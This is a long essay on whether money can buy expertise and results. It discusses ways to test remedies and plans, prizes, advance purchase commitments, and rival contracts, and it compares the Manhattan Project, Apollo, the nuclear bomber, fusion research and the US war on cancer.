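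A similar trial could have identified cowpox, even if the people running it knew no medicine. Suppose French officials had collected 1,000 supposed preventives, of which only cowpox worked. They could have given each one to a volunteer who had never had smallpox, inoculated the volunteer with smallpox, and then retested the ones that seemed to work. If inoculation infected nine out of ten unprotected people, about 100 useless preventives would pass the first round, ten the second and one the third. After five rounds, the chance that any useless preventive was left would be about 1 per cent.

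The whole search would take about 1,100 volunteers, because most remedies fail right away. The Suttons charged half a guinea to inoculate people who arranged their own board and nursing. At that price, inoculating them all would cost less than £600, a small fraction of what Catherine paid Dimsdale.

The officials could still have missed cowpox. Jesty didn't publicise his experiment, so they might never have heard of it unless a reward had persuaded him to come forward. They might also have tested cowpox badly. *The Evidence Relative to Dr. Jenner's Petition* (1802) recounts how one doctor cited some children in Oxford as proof that cowpox did not protect people, and how other witnesses then showed that the children had never had cowpox. Many early vaccinators could not recognise a true cowpox blister, and a buyer who relied on them might have rejected a method that worked.

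Even a buyer who knows nothing about the subject can do well with repeated chances. Another reader of Wentworth's essay pointed to results in computer science that show this. In the simplest, 1,000 advisers answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and one of them is always right. The buyer follows the majority each time, then dismisses everyone who was wrong. Whenever the majority is wrong, the buyer dismisses at least half the remaining advisers, so the buyer can make at most nine mistakes. Doubling the number of advisers raises that limit by only one. Wentworth answered that such methods suit the easy cases, in which the buyer soon learns who was right.

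### Could a billionaire buy a cure for cancer?

As Wentworth noted in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Bezos wouldn't know whom to trust with a billion dollars to cure cancer, even if somebody had a plan that would work. A finished cure would be much easier to judge, because in a trial of a drug that cured a deadly cancer, patients who would otherwise have died would live. But the person in Wentworth's example has only a plan, and the only way to test it fully is to spend the billion.

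Testing 1,000 such plans in full would cost $1 trillion, but cheap early tests could greatly reduce that. Suppose a $1 million test rejects nine out of ten bad plans, a $10 million test rejects nine out of ten of the bad plans that remain, and a $100 million test does the same again. Bezos could then screen all 1,000 plans and fully test the one or two survivors for about $5 billion in total.

This assumes that the good plan passes every early test. If it has an even chance of passing each one, it passes all three only one time in eight. Scannell complains that the laboratory models used in drug research are often unreliable in this way. So how much of Wentworth's claim is right depends on how good the early tests are.

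One reader proposed that Bezos offer $5 billion for a cure and smaller rewards for each step towards it, and leave inventors to borrow what they need. But an inventor who needs a billion dollars must first convince a lender, who may be no better than Bezos at judging plans. The offer might still help, because there are many lenders and one may understand the work.

Readers distinguished two claims in Wentworth's essay. The weak claim is that knowledge can become the bottleneck, and the strong claim is that it nearly always is the bottleneck above some level of wealth. One reader at first dismissed the essay as trivially true, but later repeated its title about a dozen times when explaining career decisions and discussing strategy.

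The strong claim is harder to defend, because a funder may know which ten-year trial to run and still have to wait ten years. The reader who separated the claims suggested that an expert in a goal is anyone who can achieve it with a reasonable amount of time and money. That definition would save the strong claim, but only by counting every failure of a well-funded programme as a lack of expertise, so no evidence could count against it.

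### Finding an answer and checking one

A buyer who can't judge experts may still be able to judge what they produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Similarly, finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can quickly multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer.

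The advantage can disappear if the seller leaves out the working. For example, someone can multiply two enormous primes and announce only the result. Checking that this number is the product of two primes could take far longer than producing it did. A buyer should therefore ask for both the answer and evidence that makes it easy to check.

Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though people can quickly check that it works. Wentworth uses software to make the opposite point, that a buyer who can't program will usually end up with bad code. They have different qualities in mind, since a user can see whether the photographs load but not whether the code will be expensive to maintain or easy to attack. Another programmer can usually confirm a reported security flaw, but it is much harder to confirm that there are no flaws, because that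 means ruling out every possible attack.

### Prizes

A prize lets a buyer pay for a result without choosing who will produce it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000, 200 times the Astronomer Royal's annual salary, for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. To earn the full sum, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree, or 30 nautical miles at the equator, on a voyage to the West Indies. The Earth turns half a degree in two minutes, so a clock used to find longitude could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day on a six-week voyage.

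Isaac Newton had told Parliament that nobody had yet made a clock that could keep accurate time despite a ship's motion and changes in temperature and humidity. Many astronomers expected the solution to come from observing the Moon. The Board of Longitude, which ran the competition, could test either method by comparing a ship's calculated position with its true one, so it did not have to settle this argument.

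In 1759 John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, finished the watch that met the standard. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62 it lost about five seconds in 81 days, not counting its usual daily error. The Board suspected luck and asked for another trial. On the way to Barbados in 1764 the watch was off by 39 seconds, which put the ship's position off by about ten miles, a third of the error the rules allowed.

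Even then Harrison did not get the full sum. The law also required a method to be "practicable and useful at sea", and the Board doubted that a single watch met that condition, since other makers might be unable to copy it. In 1765, after he explained how the watch worked, the Board raised his reward to £10,000. Parliament gave him another £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80.

The contestants bore most of the cost of failure, though the Board had given Harrison grants since 1737, and he might not have been able to continue without them. He also faced the risk that the judges would interpret the prize's terms against him even if his clocks worked.

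Parliament can also reward people after the work is done. It gave Edward Jenner, the doctor who had made cowpox vaccination widely known, £10,000 in 1802 and another £20,000 in 1807. By then it was fairly easy to tell that vaccination worked, but the 1802 committee also had to hear rival claims about who had thought of it. Jesty's supporters put his case to Parliament, but he didn't petition in person and received nothing.

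### Why a million dollars bought so little mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Over the next 25 years mathematicians solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman, who solved it, had begun working towards a proof before the prize existed, and turned down the money.

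Nobody has measured how much extra work the prizes produced, but there is good reason to expect very little. Suppose a mathematician who spends ten years on one of the problems has a 1 per cent chance of solving it. The prize is worth $10,000 on average, or $1,000 for each year of work, and the mathematician still needs a salary meanwhile. Anyone with a much better chance could already expect fame and a choice of jobs for solving the problem. Only a few people had the training to make a serious attempt, and a prize paid only after a solution does not train more.

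The prize was also much smaller than the one for longitude, relative to what its likely contestants earned. A million dollars was a little over ten years' pay for a senior American professor in 2000. In any case, the institute partly wanted to draw public attention to the problems, and it could do that without changing what mathematicians worked on.

Perelman posted his work online in 2002 and 2003, and several teams spent about three years filling in the details before mathematicians generally accepted it. Checking took longer than one might expect, but it was not the main difficulty, and the institute only had to wait for mathematicians to agree. It paid nothing for failed attempts; the mathematicians and the universities that employed them bore that cost.

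### Promising to buy what does not exist yet

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product if somebody makes it. The best known was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies had little reason to build factories for countries that couldn't pay much, so in 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward buying the vaccines.

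Any company that joined had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and received another $3.50 on each early dose until its share of the fund ran out. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, which was 15 per cent of the target, so each could earn 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. This raised the price to $7 for about the first 64 million of each company's doses, and the average price over all 300 million to $4.25.

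The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that three vaccines had been developed and more than 150 million children immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that vaccination rates in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Kremer had helped devise the idea, so he was not neutral.

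The comparison with rotavirus doesn't prove that the promise caused the difference. GSK and Pfizer were also far along in developing their vaccines before the scheme began, so the scheme is better evidence that such a promise can pay for factories and speed up supply than that it can pay for a discovery.

The donors needed experts to check that each vaccine was safe and effective and covered the right strains of the bacterium. Countries also had to ask for the vaccine, which reduced the risk of buying one that met the specification but that nobody wanted. If a vaccine had failed, its maker would have borne the cost. But even though the donors paid only for successful vaccines, they could not easily see what a dose cost to make, which made it hard to judge a fair price. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that they were overpaying.

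### Paying rivals

A buyer can also fund several teams and compare what they produce. In 2014 NASA chose two companies to build spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It rated Boeing's proposal above SpaceX's, and awarded Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion. SpaceX carried its first astronauts in 2020. Boeing carried its first in 2024, but its capsule had thruster trouble and NASA brought it back without its crew.

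NASA employs some of the world's best judges of spacecraft, yet if it had backed only its favourite capsule, it would have been without a working one for years. The test that mattered was simply whether a capsule could take people up and bring them home safely. NASA bore part of the cost of failure, because it paid both companies as they reached agreed milestones. The prices were fixed, so the companies had to cover any overruns, and by early 2025 Boeing had recorded losses of about $2 billion.

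This method suits small teams better than a prize does, because the teams get money before they succeed. It also partly brings back Wentworth's problem, since the buyer has to decide which teams to fund.

### When there is no good test

All of these methods need a test that buyer and seller accept in advance. A government could offer a billion dollars for a theory that explains consciousness, but philosophers and scientists disagree about what would count as an explanation. The judges would have to pick a side, and contestants would tailor their theories to the judges' views. Wentworth thinks the hardest part of hiring experts is often an earlier step, working out which questions to ask.

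A test of the result may exist but take too long. Suppose a company can develop a treatment that slows ageing, and a funder promises it $1 billion if patients are healthier after 30 years. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, that promise is worth only about $57 million to them today. They must also trust that the funder will still exist and will keep its word. The funder could pay sooner based on a blood test, but only if it already knew that the test predicted health decades later.

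Contestants can also pass a test without doing what the buyer wanted. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A drug company can mislead a buyer by reporting only its successful trials. If it runs 20 trials of a useless drug, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look like a success. The buyer can prevent this by making companies register every trial before it starts, but has to know enough to ask for that.

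One reader suggested using contests to identify experts, such as the public duels that mathematicians fought in the sixteenth century, or videos in which a lockpicker opens popular locks. Wentworth objected that a buyer may pay for whatever is easy to demonstrate. For example, the lockpicker can show that a lock is weak, but burglars may be coming in through the window.

A larger reward can make an imperfect test less useful. Suppose one person has a real solution, and the test passes that person but also wrongly passes 1 per cent of bluffers. If the reward attracts 100 bluffers, about one of them will pass, and the buyer has about an even chance of choosing correctly. If a bigger reward attracts 10,000 bluffers, about 100 will pass, and the buyer's chance falls to about 1 per cent. An entry fee would discourage bluffers, but it might also deter someone with a real solution.

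## The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and fusion power

The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb and the Apollo programme landed people on the Moon, each in less than ten years. How well these famous successes show what money can achieve depends on what scientists already knew when the spending began and on how many similar programmes failed.

### The Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in December 1938. Within months, physicists found that each split released more than one neutron, so one split could set off others in a chain reaction. By 1941 a group in California had made plutonium and shown that it splits too. When the US Army took over the work in 1942, physicists had good reason to believe a bomb was possible and a rough idea of how to build one, but they did not have the material to make it.

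Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope needed for a bomb, uranium-235, and it is chemically almost identical to the rest. There were several ways to separate it, and nobody knew which would work on a large scale. The Army built plants for three of them at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from all three Oak Ridge plants working together. Oak Ridge and Hanford took more than three-quarters of the project's money, while Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

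Some of this spending bought spare capacity for unexpected problems. The first large Hanford reactor shut down soon after it started in September 1944, because the reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons. The physicists' design had about 1,500 fuel channels, but cautious engineers at DuPont, which built the reactor, had added about 500 more. Loading those with fuel overcame the effect of the xenon.

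Los Alamos had met a more serious surprise that summer, when tests showed that its planned plutonium bomb would fizzle. The design fired one piece of plutonium into another, but the first plutonium from a reactor gave off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would start before the pieces met. In July 1944 the laboratory gave up this design and moved much of its staff to implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The new design worked in a test in July 1945.

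The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or roughly $34 billion in today's money. At its peak, the project took 0.4 per cent of national output. The first estimate had been about $148 million, with completion in 1944, but a budget anywhere near that figure would not have produced a bomb.

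### Apollo

When President John F. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. But the laws that govern a spacecraft's path had been known since Newton, and work on the F-1, the engine that would lift the Moon rocket, had begun in the 1950s.

One of the hardest remaining problems was that the burning fuel in the F-1 engine began to oscillate violently in some tests, which could destroy the engine within a fraction of a second. Engineers had no theory that could predict which designs would be stable, so they changed the plate that sprayed fuel into the chamber, set off small bombs inside the running engine and measured how quickly the flame settled. Solving the problem took about 2,000 full-scale tests. These were expensive, but each gave a quick and clear answer, so money could make up for the missing theory.

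Other problems included joining two spacecraft in orbit, which nobody had done before 1966, and building a computer small enough to fly. A fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

The Congressional Research Service reports that Apollo cost $19.4 billion by NASA's count, or roughly $150 billion in today's money. Apollo and the atomic bomb program each took 0.4 per cent of national output at its peak.

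### An aircraft that did not fly on nuclear power

Two months before he proposed the Moon landing, Kennedy cancelled a programme to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. The US Army Air Forces had begun the work in 1946, when reactors and jet engines both already existed. A jet engine burns fuel to heat compressed air, and the plan was to heat the air with a reactor instead. Engineers in Idaho ran a jet engine this way on the ground in 1956.

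The main difficulty was protecting the crew from radiation. Suppose the reactor fits inside a sphere 1.5 metres across, and a shield must reduce its gamma rays a millionfold to keep the crew safe. About 5 centimetres of lead reduces energetic gamma rays tenfold, so the shield has to be 30 centimetres thick and weighs 35 tonnes. Shielding against neutrons requires a different material, such as water, and a 60-centimetre layer around the lead adds 14 tonnes. A bigger budget would not make a shield of these materials lighter.

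A large bomber could carry 49 tonnes, since some took off with more than twice that weight in fuel. But the reactor, ducts and engines were heavy too, and the reactor could not heat the air as much as burning fuel did, so the aircraft would have been slow. Designers saved weight by putting part of the shielding around the cockpit instead of the reactor, but this exposed ground crews to more radiation. A crash could also have scattered radioactive material. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted bomber made 47 flights with a working reactor on board, but the reactor never powered the engines.

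Meanwhile, long-range missiles and mid-air refuelling had made the aircraft less necessary. Kennedy told Congress that after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, a militarily useful version was still a remote prospect.

That was about half the cash cost of the atomic bomb, but prices had risen and the spending was spread over three times as long. It averaged about 0.02 per cent of national output, so a defender of the programme could say it never had enough money to succeed. More money might well have produced an aircraft that flew on nuclear power, but it would have done much less to produce one an air force wanted to use.

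### Why the famous cases mislead

"If we can put a man on the Moon" became a standard way to begin a complaint about an unsolved problem. The Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology* still recommends Apollo as a guide for setting national research priorities. The bomb and the Moon landing are persuasive examples because anyone can see that they worked and people had doubted they would.

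People choose the atomic bomb and the Moon landing as examples because they succeeded. Suppose governments start 100 crash programmes and 20 reach their goals. If half the successes become famous but only one in forty of the failures does, people will remember ten successes and two failures. They will think such programmes succeed five times in six, when the true rate is one in five.

Governments also tend to choose goals that already look achievable. In April 1961 Kennedy asked his vice-president which space goals the United States could reach before the Soviet Union. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing, partly because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so both countries would have to develop one. Apollo is therefore evidence that money can achieve a goal that experts chose because they thought it was achievable with enough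 funding.

The 2010 blog post *Could a new “Manhattan Project” produce radically new energy sources?* by Fabius Maximus argues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were both engineering projects whose underlying science was already well developed. This is fair for Apollo but less so for the bomb, because the plutonium problem was a scientific discovery, made two years into the project, that made the existing design unworkable.

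According to the Congressional Research Service, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal, and the government was the only customer, so the results didn't have to compete on price. The US government spent more on energy research between 1974 and 2008 than on Apollo ($118 billion compared with $98 billion, in 2008 dollars). But it spread the energy money over 35 years and several goals, some of which conflicted, and the results had to appeal to private companies.

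### Fusion and the plan of 1976

Controlled fusion has a clearer goal than energy research in general, but people still disagree about why it has taken so long. A fusion power station would join light nuclei, most likely deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and use the heat released. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach roughly 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, and it loses its heat if it touches a wall.

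The plasma must also be dense enough and hold its heat for long enough. Physicists combine these requirements by multiplying the number of nuclei per cubic metre by the number of seconds the plasma holds its heat. For a plasma of deuterium and tritium to keep itself hot, the product has to be about 2 × 10^20. Magnets can hold a plasma of 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, and this plasma would need to hold its heat for two seconds. Lasers can instead crush a fuel pellet, making it so dense that it needs to hold its heat for less than a billionth of a second.

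In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would learn to control fusion within 20 years. Dean recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that plasma proved much harder to contain than scientists had hoped. Progress sped up in the late 1960s, when Soviet physicists reported much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets.

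In its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the US agency in charge of fusion, worked out how soon it could produce a demonstration power plant at five levels of effort, each with a different budget. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the plant starts up.

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost |
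|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | perhaps never | not given |
| II. Moderate growth | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | about 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The accelerated programme would have cost the least, because a slower one would have had to cover its laboratories' running costs for more years. Going faster raised the total cost only in the plan to finish by 1990. The aggressive programme, which ERDA used as its reference case, would cost between $55 billion and $80 billion in today's money, depending on the price index.

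These dates were all tentative. The planners intended to review tokamak physics in 1979, and a decision to wait for more results could have delayed the reference plant from 1998 to 2004. They also wrote that they could not calculate how the overall risk differed between the five levels.

### The case that fusion was starved

Congress endorsed the goal in 1980 with an act that called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort. But the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried out the act. Dean, who led the team that wrote the 1976 plan, says the magnetic fusion programme went downhill from then on. The 1990 budget was $318 million, or less than $180 million in 1978 dollars. The reference plan had called for $746 million that year.

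The United States also did not build the machines in the plan. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, already approved in 1976, was the last large one. In 1986 a government advisory board, ERAB (1986), fully endorsed a machine to test a plasma that could keep itself hot, but nobody built it. The same year, Livermore laboratory in California finished a different type of fusion machine, which had cost more than $350 million, and the government closed it before its first experiment.

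According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, Congress provided 40 per cent less for 1996 than the Department of Energy had requested. The fusion budget fell from $365 million to $244 million. The department then cancelled its next tokamak and stopped planning a demonstration plant.

The table compares this with the other programmes. The dollar figures for fusion are for 1995 alone, before the cut.

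| Programme | Spending at the time | In today's money | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | $34 billion | 0.4% at peak |
| Apollo | $19.4 billion | $150 billion | 0.4% at peak |
| Nuclear aircraft | about $1 billion | about $10 billion | 0.02% on average |
| Magnetic fusion in 1995 | $365 million | about $750 million | 0.005% |

The timing of the cuts suggests that Congress did not make them because fusion was failing. The Department of Energy (1985) explained in its plan that fusion was still desirable but that energy had become less urgent. When the largest cut came in 1996, experiments at Princeton and San Diego had just reduced heat losses to levels that the department described as "previously thought unattainable". The department had an interest in praising its own experiments, but there had been no sudden failure to prompt the cut.

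Nobody paid for the 1976 plan, so its missed date of 1998 is little evidence of whether it would have worked. The plan might still have failed with funding.

### The case that plasma kept surprising physicists

ERDA wanted to choose the next large tokamak in 1979. In the early 1980s physicists found that strongly heating a tokamak's plasma made it lose heat faster. A machine designed in 1979 would have relied on measurements made before this discovery, and might well have been too small to do its job.

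In 1982 a German team unexpectedly found that, above a certain heating power, their plasma suddenly settled into a state in which it held its heat much longer. Designers of later tokamaks, including the largest one now under construction, have relied on this "high-confinement mode". But physicists could not reliably predict how much heating would trigger it until a Swiss group published a model in 2026, as Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*.

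Both discoveries came from expensive experiments, so neither shows that money was useless. With more funding, researchers might have made them earlier, but they still could not have designed their next machine around the discoveries before making them. Under the 1976 plan, each large tokamak took about six years to build.

One fusion project did get most of its requested funding. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore cost about $3.5 billion and opened in 2009. It fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of fuel. The US government paid for it mainly to study nuclear weapons without testing them. Its scientists aimed by 2012 to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in, and their computer models predicted that they would. The attempts in 2011 and 2012 fell far short.

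The National Ignition Facility took another ten years to get more energy out of the fuel than its lasers delivered. According to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), the team used better instruments and three-dimensional simulations to find out what was spoiling the implosions, then improved the capsules and raised the laser energy. In August 2021 a shot released more than 1.3 megajoules, which Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) reported as 25 times the 2018 record. Several attempts to repeat it produced about half as much energy or less, partly because of tiny flaws in the capsules. In December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15.

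Later shots have produced much more energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and 8.6 in April 2025, the latter about four times what the lasers delivered. But 8.6 megajoules is only 2.4 kilowatt-hours, and the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is good evidence that a fully funded machine can miss its target date because of missing knowledge. It doesn't show that tokamaks would have done the same, since NIF crushes a fuel pellet with lasers and a tokamak holds a plasma with magnets, which are different problems. NIF has also had funding problems. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), by the facility's director, attributes damage that forced the team to limit the lasers to 1.9 megajoules to late maintenance funding. If the money arrives, an upgrade meant to raise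 the yield above 30 megajoules should start operating in 2032.

### ITER

The largest fusion project is ITER, a tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds at a time, but it will not generate electricity. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), its budget had grown from about $5 billion to more than $22 billion by 2024, not including about €5 billion for the latest delay.

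According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), ITER was originally due to make its first plasma in 2018, and in 2016 its council moved the date to 2025. Under the present schedule, given in ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), research is due to start in 2034, and experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power station, in 2039.

ITER blamed these delays on the pandemic, faulty components, parts that were harder to make than expected and over-optimistic planning. Neither a shortage of money nor unexpected plasma behaviour explains most of them. The way the partners share the work has also added to the delays. Europe and South Korea divided the nine sections of the steel chamber between them, and Europe delivered its last one in 2026, sixteen years after it began manufacturing. A single buyer with the same budget could have chosen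 its suppliers for speed, but ITER's members contribute largely by making parts, and each wants its own industry to gain the experience.

The work has gone better since the new schedule. Workers installed the sixth of nine chamber modules almost six months early, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh went in on 25–26 November 2026.

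### Private money

Private investment in fusion has recently grown sharply. Companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, and $14.24 billion over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*. Apollo's share of American output, 0.4 per cent, would be about $130 billion a year today. The 56 fusion companies surveyed are also pursuing many designs, so each design gets only a fraction of the total.

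The best-funded fusion company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has raised about $4 billion, according to *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn* (Dina, 2026). It grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a publicly funded tokamak set a record for plasma pressure on its last day of operation in 2016. The company is now building its own tokamak, SPARC. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), written for the company, predicts that SPARC will be the second machine, after NIF, to get more energy from fusion than it puts into the fuel.

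SPARC depends on a discovery that no fusion programme planned. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich found the first of a new family of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. Manufacturers later learned to make these superconductors into tape, and magnets wound with it can produce much stronger fields. Other things being equal, the fusion power per cubic metre of plasma rises with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's field is 12.2 tesla and ITER's is 5.3, so SPARC should produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre and can be far smaller.

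Nobody could have bought this tape in 1976. A large budget could have partly made up for its absence, because researchers could have built a much larger machine with ordinary superconductors, as ITER's members are doing.

Other companies are at earlier stages. General Fusion in Canada announced in October 2026 that it had heated plasma to about 12 million degrees, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). That is roughly an eighth of the temperature a power plant needs. In August, NNSA (2026) announced that Pacific Fusion had broken ground on a research site in New Mexico.

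About 70 per cent of the companies expect a fusion plant to sell electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*. They need investors to believe this. Government forecasts have been wrong before, as when the Department of Energy's budget request for 1996 aimed to have a demonstration plant running by about 2025.

### Telling the two explanations apart

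The United States did only about a third of the world's fusion research, by ERDA's 1976 estimate, so the American budget alone cannot show whether more money would have produced fusion power. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had their own programmes, and none of them built a power plant either. But none of them spent at close to the rate of the Manhattan Project, so the world has never tried a crash programme for fusion.

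Fully funded machines are better evidence, because a shortage of money cannot explain their results. NIF reached its target ten years late. In 1994, TFTR produced more than 10 megawatts of fusion power, in line with its design, but this was only about a quarter of the power used to heat the plasma. These results make it doubtful that the maximum programme would have delivered a working plant by 1990. A plant by about 2005 is more plausible, because a programme that kept building machines would have had time to redesign them after each unexpected result.

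SPARC should provide a cleaner test, because its designers have decades of tokamak data and a large budget. If it reaches its target soon after it starts, tokamak physics is now predictable enough for money to buy that result. If it falls well short, physicists still don't know something important. Neither outcome would show how a machine designed in 1979 would have performed.

The case for more money is strongest for materials research. Neutrons from fusion will damage a reactor's walls, and the plant will have to make its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature. The 1976 plan included a test reactor for this kind of engineering in the 1980s, but no country has yet finished one. Researchers have known for fifty years that they need these tests. Many of the tests require long exposure to neutrons, so more money now will not easily make up for the late start.

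## Cancer, vaccines and the brain

Unlike the 1976 fusion plan, several programmes in medicine and biology got most of the money their backers asked for, but their results varied widely. Companies had vaccines against Covid-19 within a year of the first reported cases, but forty years of research have not produced one against HIV. Geneticists sequenced most of the human genome two years ahead of schedule, while a European project to simulate the human brain ended without achieving it. Cancer research has had more money than any of these, and people still disagree about whether it has succeeded.

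### A Moon landing for cancer

On 9 December 1969 a committee took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* to tell President Richard Nixon, "you can cure cancer". The committee had grown out of conversations between the philanthropist Mary Lasker and her allies. They quoted the cancer doctor Sidney Farber, who believed that a cure was close and that researchers lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing. The advertisement proposed conquering cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. *Cancer Crusade* (2021), an online edition of Richard Rettig's history from the 1970s, recounts that both houses of Congress unanimously adopted that date the following summer, and that no politician or scientist publicly called it preposterous.

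A panel advising the Senate then recommended raising the budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the NIH that pays for cancer research, from $230 million in 1971 to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. The panel also wanted a separate cancer agency outside the NIH. Nixon (1971), in *Statement Urging Congressional Action To Implement a National Cancer Program*, called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon. He added that "money alone will not be enough", meaning that the work also needed better organisation.

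Scientists did object once Congress began to debate the details. At a Senate hearing in March 1971, a senator asked whether spending the Moon programme's budget on cancer over the previous ten years would have conquered the disease. Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, replied "Absolutely no", and said that researchers would have put the money in the wrong places, given what they knew in 1961. John Cooper, who spoke for the medical colleges, told the senators that nobody understood cancer the way physicists had understood the science behind the bomb and the space programme. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared the plan to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity, according to Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push*.

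Some of the critics had money at stake. Medical schools received $540 million a year in federal research funds, and Cooper feared that a new agency would favour contracts for work it had planned itself over the grants that let professors choose their own topics. But Marston's answer, that the funder could not have known which research to pay for, did not depend on who would control the budget.

Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The act kept the NCI inside the NIH but let the NCI's director send a budget straight to the president. By April 1972, Nixon was asking for $378 million, twice the request for 1970 (Nixon, 1972, *Statement About Transmittal to the Congress of a Request for Supplemental Appropriations*). The NCI's budget reached about $760 million in 1976, just short of the range the panel had recommended. In 2024 it was about $7.2 billion, roughly four times the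 1971 figure after inflation. By then the institute had spent more than $150 billion since the act.

The critics kept objecting. Spiegelman complained in The Cancer Letter that funds for basic biology had fallen as cancer money rose, and that cancer research could not flourish "in the midst of a biological desert". Benno Schmidt, who had chaired the Senate's panel, answered that the cancer programme had increased the money for basic research. In March 1973 Nixon said of other spending that throwing money at problems solves nothing, and Time's *Simply throwing money at problems does not solve anything* pointed out that many doctors would say the same of his cancer plan.

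### What happened to the death rate

Nobody had cured cancer by 1976, and its age-adjusted death rate in America kept rising until 1991. By 2023 the rate had fallen 34 per cent from its 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), which means 4.8 million fewer deaths than if the rate had not fallen.

The average doesn't show the large differences between cancers. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the yearly trend in the death rate for each cancer. Compounding those trends gives the approximate totals in the middle column.

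| Cancer | Change in death rate, 1975–2023 | Average yearly change, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cervix | −65% | −0.7% |
| Colon and rectum | −55% | −1.3% |
| Breast (women) | −40% | −1.2% |
| Prostate | −40% | −0.6% |
| Lung | −30% | −4.1% |
| Melanoma | −10% | −2.8% |
| Pancreas | little change | +0.1% |
| Body of the womb | little change | +1.6% |
| Liver | +140% | 0.0% |
| All cancers | −30% | −1.5% |

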